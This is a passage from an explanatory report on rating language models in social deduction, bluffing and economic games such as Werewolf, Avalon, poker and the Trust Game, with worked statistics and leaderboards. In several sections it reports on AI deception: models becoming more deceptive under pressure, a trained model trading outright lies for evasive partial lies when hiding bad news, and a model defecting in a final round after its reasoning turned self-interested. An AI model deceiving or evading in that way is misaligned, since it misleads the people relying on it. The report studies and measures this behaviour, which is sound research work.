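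With three players, choosing the most even equilibrium no longer protects against copies, because a test entered many times gets extra weight. Liu and colleagues fixed this with a measure of evenness that counts copies as one. They tried it on 17 chatbots and 500 written prompts, adding duplicates of prompts on which the top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. Gemini fell well down the Elo ranking after 250 duplicates were added, but stayed first in theirs even after 500. The experiment shows that the method resists copies, but its first place isn't good evidence that Gemini was the best model, because Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged the answers.

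*Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that an earlier extension, payoff ratings, doesn't guarantee this protection, and offers an alternative that does. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) lets the equilibrium vary with the context of the comparison, since the best agent in one context may not be the best in another.

### The Werewolf leaderboard in Kaggle Game Arena

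Kaggle Game Arena ranks models at Werewolf with a method built on Liu and colleagues' work. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) announced the leaderboard in February. Each game has eight players: two werewolves, four ordinary villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. Each night, the Seer learns one player's role and the Doctor can protect one player.

The teams don't have equal chances. When Gemini 3 Pro played every seat under standard rules, the villagers won 73% of 500 games. Kaggle and Google DeepMind changed the rules to make the game fairer, for instance by stopping the Doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row, and the villagers' win rate fell to 57%. A model that played villager more often would still have a slightly higher overall win rate, so the leaderboard compares models role by role.

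The Equilibrium Rating starts from each model's win rate in each role. Two imaginary players each pick a model, and a third picks a role. The first two are rewarded for picking the model with the higher win rate in that role. The third is rewarded for a large gap between the two win rates, so roles in which all models do equally well count for little. Gaps that could be noise also get less weight. The method then finds a correlated equilibrium, which is a joint distribution of picks from which no player gains by deviating. It again chooses the most even such distribution. A model's rating is its average result across the opponents and roles in that distribution.

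*Game Arena* gives these results for 31,472 games, with 95% intervals in brackets. The Elo ratings come from the same games.

| Model | Equilibrium Rating | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10% (−0.01 to 0.21) | 151 (144 to 160) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.36% (−0.67 to −0.05) | 124 (116 to 132) |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% (−1.72 to −0.52) | 122 (115 to 130) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% (−1.98 to −0.64) | 110 (103 to 119) |
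| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% (−4.33 to −3.01) | 96 (89 to 105) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.23% (−6.05 to −4.41) | 50 (43 to 59) |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% (−6.17 to −4.39) | 39 (33 to 48) |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% (−7.93 to −5.63) | 0 (fixed) |

The percentages aren't win rates. The best models score close to zero and the others fall below it.

Both methods put the models in the same order, as did two voting methods that treat each result as a ballot. *Game Arena* says the equilibrium calculation separates the top models more clearly than a version of Elo for groups. Compared with the Elo ratings in the table, it separates Gemini 3 Flash from GPT-5.2 more clearly, but GPT-5.2 from Claude Opus 4.5 less clearly.

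The Equilibrium Rating is also more sensitive than Nash averaging to which models enter. Nash averaging starts from a table of who beat whom, whereas the Equilibrium Rating starts from each model's average win rate in each role, regardless of who the other seven players were. If many weak models joined, those averages would shift before the equilibrium calculation began, and a model that is especially good at fooling weak villagers could move up.

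The leaderboard's breakdown by role is useful for studying deception. The two Gemini models did well as werewolves and on the village side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did worse as the Seer, and *Game Arena* suggests they had trouble sharing what they knew without attracting suspicion.

The order at the top has since changed. On 2 April 2026, Doroshenko's newsletter on AI benchmarks reported that GPT-5.4 had entered in first place with a rating of 0.078%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at −0.38%. These are the latest dated standings. Stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra have come out since, so the standings are a poor guide to which model is best at Werewolf today.

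### How many games a ranking needs

The standard error of a win rate *p* after *n* independent games is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For a model that has won 60% of its games against one opponent, this gives:

| Games | 95% interval for the win rate | Same interval as an Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42% to 78% | −53 to +215 |
| 100 | 50.4% to 69.6% | +3 to +144 |
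| 400 | 55% to 65% | +36 to +106 |

After 30 games, the model could easily be the weaker of the two. After 100 it is probably the stronger, though the evidence is only just convincing. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many games. The formula for the margin breaks down for extreme results. After 20 wins in 20 games it gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval, a better method, gives a range of 84% to 100%. In poker, corrections for luck such as AIVAT can reduce the number of games needed.

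Ranking two models of similar strength takes many games. Gemini 3 Pro's 28-point rating lead over Gemini 3 Flash in chess corresponds to winning 54% of the time, and it would take about 600 games between them just to reduce the margin of error on that win rate to 4 percentage points. The scheduler in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* therefore assigns more matches to pairs whose order is uncertain and fewer to those already settled. This saved 61.9% of the matches in the eight of the paper's ten games that aren't played in teams.

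There is no simple formula for the margin of error when ratings are estimated from games against many opponents, so researchers usually use the bootstrap. They draw games at random from the log, with repeats, until they have as many as before, then recalculate the ratings. They do this perhaps 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of a model's ratings is its interval. The same procedure gives a range for each model's rank, which is often easier to understand. In the Werewolf data, the Elo calculation ranks GPT-5.2 third, and a voting method gives it a range from second to fourth.

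Leaderboards based on few matches often can't establish which model is best. In an early copy of Clocktower Radio's table, Kimi K2.6 led with a rating of 1747 ± 105 after 34 matches, just ahead of MiMo-V2.5-Pro. In a later copy, MiMo was first with 1737 ± 72 and Kimi second with 1712 ± 73. Neither order is strong evidence that one model is better, because the gaps were small relative to the uncertainty in the ratings.

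All these intervals are too narrow if the games aren't independent, as in Ellawela's Avalon sessions, where players could reuse a trick that had worked before. If each session has *m* games and the results within a session have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* games are worth only about

*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 400 games in 20 sessions of 20 and a correlation of 0.2, that is 400/4.8, or about 83. The margin on a 60% win rate is then 10.5 points instead of 4.8.

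The remedy is to resample whole sessions in the bootstrap. *Game Arena* does this for poker, where a session is 100 hands and models can see all the earlier hands in it. Each set of cards is played in two sessions with the seats swapped, and the luck in one partly cancels the luck in the other, so resampling the two together would be better still.

Reusing programs can also cause this problem. In McPheeters's benchmark, each model wrote five StarCraft programs, and each program played 366 games. That makes 1,830 games per model, but a program with a bad strategy uses it in all 366 of its games, so the sample size for judging how well a model writes such programs is five.

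## Comparing results across games and model families

A rating predicts results only in the game it comes from. Comparing models across games means combining results in different units, which can't simply be averaged. If a model returns 40% of the money in a Trust Game, loses 16 big blinds per 100 hands at poker and wins 55% of its Avalon games as evil, the three numbers average 26.3. Counting the same poker losses per thousand hands would change the average to −21.7.

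These results would measure different things even if they were converted to a common unit. A high win rate on the evil team is evidence that a model is skilled at deceiving when told to, while a high share returned is evidence that it is disposed to repay. Averaging the two could give the same score to a model that deceives well but returns nothing and a model that deceives poorly but returns a large share.

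### Putting scores on one scale

For skills, a researcher can rescale each result so that 0 means play that takes no skill and 1 means excellent play:

rescaled score = (score − baseline)/(reference − baseline)

In the poker tests by Provost and colleagues, always folding lost 64.6 bb/100, which can serve as the baseline. The reference is equilibrium play, which scores 0 bb/100 because it breaks even against another equilibrium player. GPT-5.3 lost 16 bb/100, so its rescaled score is (−16 + 64.6)/(0 + 64.6), or about 0.75, which means it avoided about three quarters of the loss from always folding.

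Other baselines give very different answers.

| Baseline | GPT-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold (−64.6) | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Always check or call (−241.1) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Random moves (−284.9) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

Changing the poker baseline from folding to random moves keeps the models in the same order but shrinks the gap between GPT-5.3 and Grok 4 from 0.68 to 0.15. The choice of baseline therefore affects how much poker counts when it is averaged with another game. Suppose one model loses 16 bb/100 at poker and scores 0.5 in a second game, while another loses 60 bb/100 and scores 0.8. The first model's average is higher with folding as the baseline, by 0.63 to 0.44, but the second's is higher with random moves, by 0.79 to 0.72.

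For two-player poker, folding is a better baseline than random play, because random moves do much worse than folding. Some models score below zero against this baseline (GPT-5.4 Nano gets −1.9), and the results should include these negative scores rather than cut the scale off at 0.

A baseline from one format can't be reused in another. In poker, a player who always folds loses up to 75 big blinds per 100 hands at a two-player table but only about 19 at an eight-player table, because each player posts the blinds less often. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) found that at eight-player tables, a program that always folded lost 19.8 chips per hand, while each of the six language models won between 401.5 and 699.5. Those winnings came almost entirely from another program at the table, which went all-in whenever it could and lost 3,320.8 chips per hand.

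The formula fails in some games. For example, random play is an equilibrium in Rock-Paper-Scissors, so the formula divides by zero when random moves are the baseline and equilibrium play is the reference. In coordination games, equilibrium play may be a sensible baseline rather than a target. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) uses it as the baseline for copies of one model that have to coordinate without communicating. In most types of two-player game, several models did better than this baseline.

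Counts of lies need a different correction, because some games offer more reasons to lie than others. Shi and colleagues divide the number of lies of each kind by the number of situations in which that kind was possible. For example, a model that tells 20 selfish lies in a game with 25 opportunities for them has a rate of 80%. If it tells 30 in a game with 90 opportunities, its count is higher but its rate is 33%.

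Measures of disposition, such as the share of money a model returns in a Trust Game, are best reported in their original units. Rescaling that share would require choosing which value counts as 1, and no choice is neutral. If the human average of 37% counts as 1, a model that returns half the money scores 1.35, which makes ordinary generosity look like superhuman performance.

### Model, game and interaction

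Once the scores are comparable, each one can be split into four parts: the overall average, a model effect, a game effect and an interaction. The model effect is the model's average minus the overall average, and the game effect is the game's average minus the overall average. The interaction is whatever remains. Here are invented deception rates for two models.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
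| **Model P** | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| **Model Q** | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| **Average** | 60% | 35% | 47.5% |

P's model effect is +2.5 points and Game 1's effect is +12.5, so without an interaction P would deceive in 47.5 + 2.5 + 12.5 = 62.5% of its Game 1 runs. It actually deceives in 80%, so the interaction is +17.5. In Game 2 the interaction is −17.5.

With two models and two games, the models' ranking reverses between games exactly when the interaction is larger than the model effect. Here the interaction is seven times as large, and the data support the claim that P deceives more than Q in Game 1 and less in Game 2. P is more deceptive on average, but a researcher who ran only Game 2 would have concluded the opposite. Calling P "deceptive" without naming the game is also misleading, because the description fits P's behaviour in Game 1 but not in Game 2.

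Random variation can look like an interaction between model and game, so each combination needs repeated runs. With 100 runs per combination, the margin of error on this interaction is about 4 points, so chance clearly doesn't explain the observed 17.5 points.

Large interactions between model and game occur in practice. For example, Llama 4 Maverick acted against nearly all its announcements in one game and a tenth of them in another. Skill ratings show interactions too. *SocialGym* (He et al.) rated Gemma3-27B at 1053 and the much smaller Gemma3-4B at 903 in hidden-role games, but at 954 and 1019 in bluffing games such as Liar's Dice. Across these two kinds of game, the model effect is 21 points and the interaction is 54.

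The conditions within a game can also affect models differently. *DecepEval* found that models with low deception rates under neutral conditions could become much more deceptive under pressure, enough to reverse their ranking. *Four Bridges* warns that its ranking, which is based on a single game, may change with the incentives, the number of players or repetition.

### Claims about a model family

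Poker scores varied far more among OpenAI's models than among the best models from different companies. OpenAI's models ranged from −16 to −189.7 bb/100, a spread of 174, while the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored −16, −20.4 and −30.1, a spread of 14. One model's result is therefore weak evidence for the claims people often make about its maker, such as "OpenAI's models are better at poker than Google's".

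A claim about a model family should be based on several versions, including small and large ones. Affonso found that a model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than its size or generation, and Anthropic's four largest models all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. But its two smaller Haiku models cooperated only about 40% of the time, and two other companies swapped ranks on cooperation within a few generations.

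| Company | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini, 50.3% | GPT-5 Mini, 6.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8.3% | Gemini 3 Flash, 56.8% |

OpenAI's model cooperated more than Google's in the older pair but much less in the newer one, so claims about a model family need dates. They also need to compare models of the same tier. Affonso describes a 33-fold fall in cooperation at OpenAI, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller class of model. Between the two Mini models, cooperation fell eightfold.

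Reasoning effort can affect results more than which company made the model. GPT-5.4 lost 17.8 bb/100 at its highest setting and 57.5 with no reasoning. Higher settings also cost more, so a fair comparison matches the cost or at least reports it. GPT-5.4's run at the highest setting cost $1,915, compared with $323 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $72 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.3 at its second-highest setting is closer to Claude in cost, at $288. It lost 18.2 bb/100, which is 2.2 less than Claude, but that difference is far smaller than the uncertainty.

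Costs, like scores, are hard to average across games because one game can use much more text than another. Plomecka and colleagues divide a model's cost in each game by the average cost of all models in that game, then take the geometric mean of these ratios. With two games, a model that costs four times the average in one and the average in the other gets an index of 2.

All the models also need to use the same harness. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) reports that even carefully written prompts could make scores vary by more than one standard deviation. If each company's models use a different harness, a difference in scores between families may come from the prompts.

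### Whether results carry over to other games

A direct way to test whether two games draw on the same skill is to train a model on one and see whether it gets better at the other. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on three hidden-role games: Werewolves, Undercover and Insider. They first trained it to imitate three stronger models, using those models' turns from games they had won. It then played many games itself, with a reward based on whether it won. The researchers tested it against Gemma-3-27B on those games and on three hidden-role games it had never trained on: Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon.

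| Stage | Win rate, trained games | Win rate, new games |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After learning from wins and losses | 81.1% | 54.4% |

Training by imitation made the model much better at the three games it trained on but no better at the others, so a high score after such training would be a poor guide to wider skill. Learning from wins and losses, however, raised scores by 24 points on the trained games and about 15 on the new ones.

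The 54.4% is a favourable figure because it is the main run's best result on the new games at any point in training. With more training, the model's win rate rose to 85.6% on the trained games but fell to 44.7% on the new ones. By the point where the main run reached 54.4%, a second run with the same method had dropped to 38.1% on the new games, no better than the untrained model. Ten shorter runs averaged 45.8%. Some transfer is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

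Skill at deception carried over to a new opponent less well than skill at detection. Against Gemma, learning from wins and losses raised the model's win rate on the hidden side, which has to deceive, from 51.9% to 74.4%. Against Qwen3.8-27B, which the model had never met, the hidden-side win rate stayed at 37.5%, so the model had apparently learned to fool Gemma rather than opponents in general. The win rate on the majority side, which has to find the deceivers, rose by about 16 points against either opponent.

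Training raised the model's rating across 17 games by 42 points, mostly because of gains in hidden-role games. Its results in bluffing games and in simple matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma didn't change significantly.

Training also changed how the model deceived outside games. In AI-LieDar, a test in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, outright lies fell from 62% of conversations before training to 31% at the end. However, after the imitation stage, partial lies such as evasive answers rose from 27% to 45%, while the share of truthful answers didn't change significantly. Counting only outright lies would have made the model look more honest.

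We can also look for shared skill by checking whether different games rank models in the same order. *SocialGym* has the most detailed results, for ten models. The table shows how well each game family's ranking of the models matches the ranking over all 18 competitive games, where 1 means an identical order. The last column gives roughly the highest match to expect if the family measured the same skill as the full set and the rankings differed only because of noise.

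| Family of games | Match with overall ranking | Highest match to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Social strategy | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Normal-form (matrix games) | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Bluffing | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Economic | 0.04 | 0.82 |

The ceiling is the square root of the ranking's reliability, which the researchers estimated by comparing random halves of the data. The ceiling is approximate, so the social strategy games can exceed it, especially because they count toward the overall ranking. Hidden-role games supply 43% of the matches, which helps explain their 0.96, but weighting all five families equally hardly changes the overall order.

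The last three families fall too far below their ceilings for noise to be the only reason. How closely they would agree for other models is much less certain, because with only ten models, a correlation of 0.55 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9.

A high score in one game can come from a weakness that would be a disadvantage in others. Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but ranked first in three games. One was Insider, where players find a secret word by asking questions and then try to identify the insider, who knew the word from the start. Qwen's questions were so poor that the insider usually had to name the word, which revealed their role. Qwen's players caught the insider in 76% of the games in which someone found the word, compared with 26% for the much stronger GPT-5-mini.

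A model's disposition in one game doesn't necessarily carry over to another. In Affonso's study, models that cooperated about 70% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not demand less than other models when bargaining.

### For and against a single overall score

A single score across games makes it easy to see a general improvement that few people would notice in a table of 20 models and ten games. It also lets buyers rank models to find the strongest one at a given price, and it averages out some of the luck in each game.

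Plomecka and colleagues fit one rating to the results of ten games and give every game the same total weight, so a game with ten times as many matches doesn't count ten times as much. When they add new models, they hold the average rating of the unchanged older models fixed, so a rise in the top rating means better play. They also publish separate ratings for each game.

The main objection to an overall score is that it hides trade-offs. *M3-BENCH*, a set of 24 mixed-motive games by Xie and colleagues, makes these visible by scoring each model separately on its actions, its written reasoning, and its messages to other players. Rule-based programs score the actions, and a language model judges the reasoning and messages. The table averages the published scores over the benchmark's four levels of difficulty.

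| Player | Behaviour | Written reasoning | Communication | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.7 | 87.1 | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.8 | 86.1 | 83.9 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5 pro | 88.0 | 93.4 | 74.5 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 85.9 | 91.4 | 75.0 | 84.1 |
| People | 83.0 | 80.4 | 86.0 | 83.1 |

GPT-5 pro and Gemini 3 Pro have almost the same average score, but GPT-5 pro scores higher on reasoning and lower on communication. That difference would matter to someone choosing a model to negotiate with suppliers. Xie and colleagues call this pattern "overthink–undercommunicate" and found it in all three models they classed as reasoning models.

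Reasoning effort may explain much of the gap between the two companies' models. According to the study's list of models, Gemini 3 Deep Think was the same underlying model as Gemini 3 Pro, with extended thinking turned on. Communication was 9 points lower with extended thinking on, a difference about as large as the gap between the companies' models.

One weakness of the profiles is that Claude Opus 4.5 both judged the written reasoning and played the games, although the researchers found no significant sign that judges favoured models from their own family. For the best models, the averages also don't support Xie and colleagues' conclusion that people are more consistent than the models across the three scores. Claude's three scores are within 2 points of one another, and people's are within 6.

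A profile can still show what an average hides. In one ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated for nine rounds and then defected. Its cooperation rate was 90%, but the judge's score for self-interest in its reasoning rose from 34 in the first three rounds to 63 in the next six and 94 in the last.

Computing an overall score requires choosing how to weight its components. The choice mattered little in *M3-BENCH*, where four other weightings left the top three models unchanged. It would matter more in a suite like *SocialGym*, where model rankings differ greatly between some families of games.

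An overall score is reasonable for skill, where every model is trying to win and higher is better, provided researchers fix the weights in advance and report the separate results alongside it. The score should not include dispositions such as generosity. If a model becomes more generous and worse at poker, no choice of weights can show whether it has improved or declined overall.

### A worked comparison

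Suppose a company compares two hypothetical models, Aster and Birch. It tests one version of each in the same week, at medium reasoning effort, with the same harness and at nearly equal cost. Fewer than 2% of games contain an invalid move.

In the Trust Game, each model plays the receiver for a single round without being told a goal. As a control, it gets the same unequal amounts without anyone having sent them. In poker, each model plays 5,000 hands against a near-equilibrium program, and the results are corrected for luck. In Avalon, each model takes every seat on the evil team in 400 games and every seat on the good team in another 400, against the same four reference opponents. The ranges are 95% margins of error.

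| Measure | Aster | Birch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Game, share returned | 45% ± 2 | 20% ± 2 | 25 ± 3 |
| Control, share given | 40% ± 2 | 5% ± 1 | 35 ± 2 |
| Poker, bb/100 | −40 ± 8 | −20 ± 7 | 20 ± 11 |
| Avalon, wins as evil | 52% ± 5 | 58% ± 5 | 6 ± 7 |
| Avalon, wins as good | 46% ± 5 | 35% ± 5 | 11 ± 7 |

The company rescales only the last three rows, which measure skill. For poker, its reference points are always folding and equilibrium play. For Avalon, they are the win rates of a simple program (45% as evil, 30% as good) and of the best model the company has tested (65% as evil, 60% as good), all against the same opponents.

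| Rescaled skill | Aster | Birch | Birch's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 0.38 | 0.69 | +0.31 ± 0.16 |
| Avalon, evil | 0.35 | 0.65 | +0.30 ± 0.34 |
| Avalon, good | 0.53 | 0.17 | −0.37 ± 0.23 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.50 | +0.08 ± 0.15 |

The averages are too close to separate, although the models clearly differ at poker and on Avalon's good team. The company's summary could read:

Birch is the better poker player, and Aster is better at working with its team to find hidden opponents in Avalon. We found no clear difference in how often they win as the evil team. As receivers in a one-round Trust Game, Aster returned 45% of the money and Birch 20%. A sender needs a third back to break even, so sending money was profitable only with Aster. Most of what Aster returned seems to be general generosity, since it gave away almost as much when nobody had sent it anything. Birch gave little in that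 case, so most of what it returned was repayment. Both models had to deceive on Avalon's evil team, so these results do not show which is more likely to lie when it has a choice. We tested one version from each developer and draw no conclusions about their other models.
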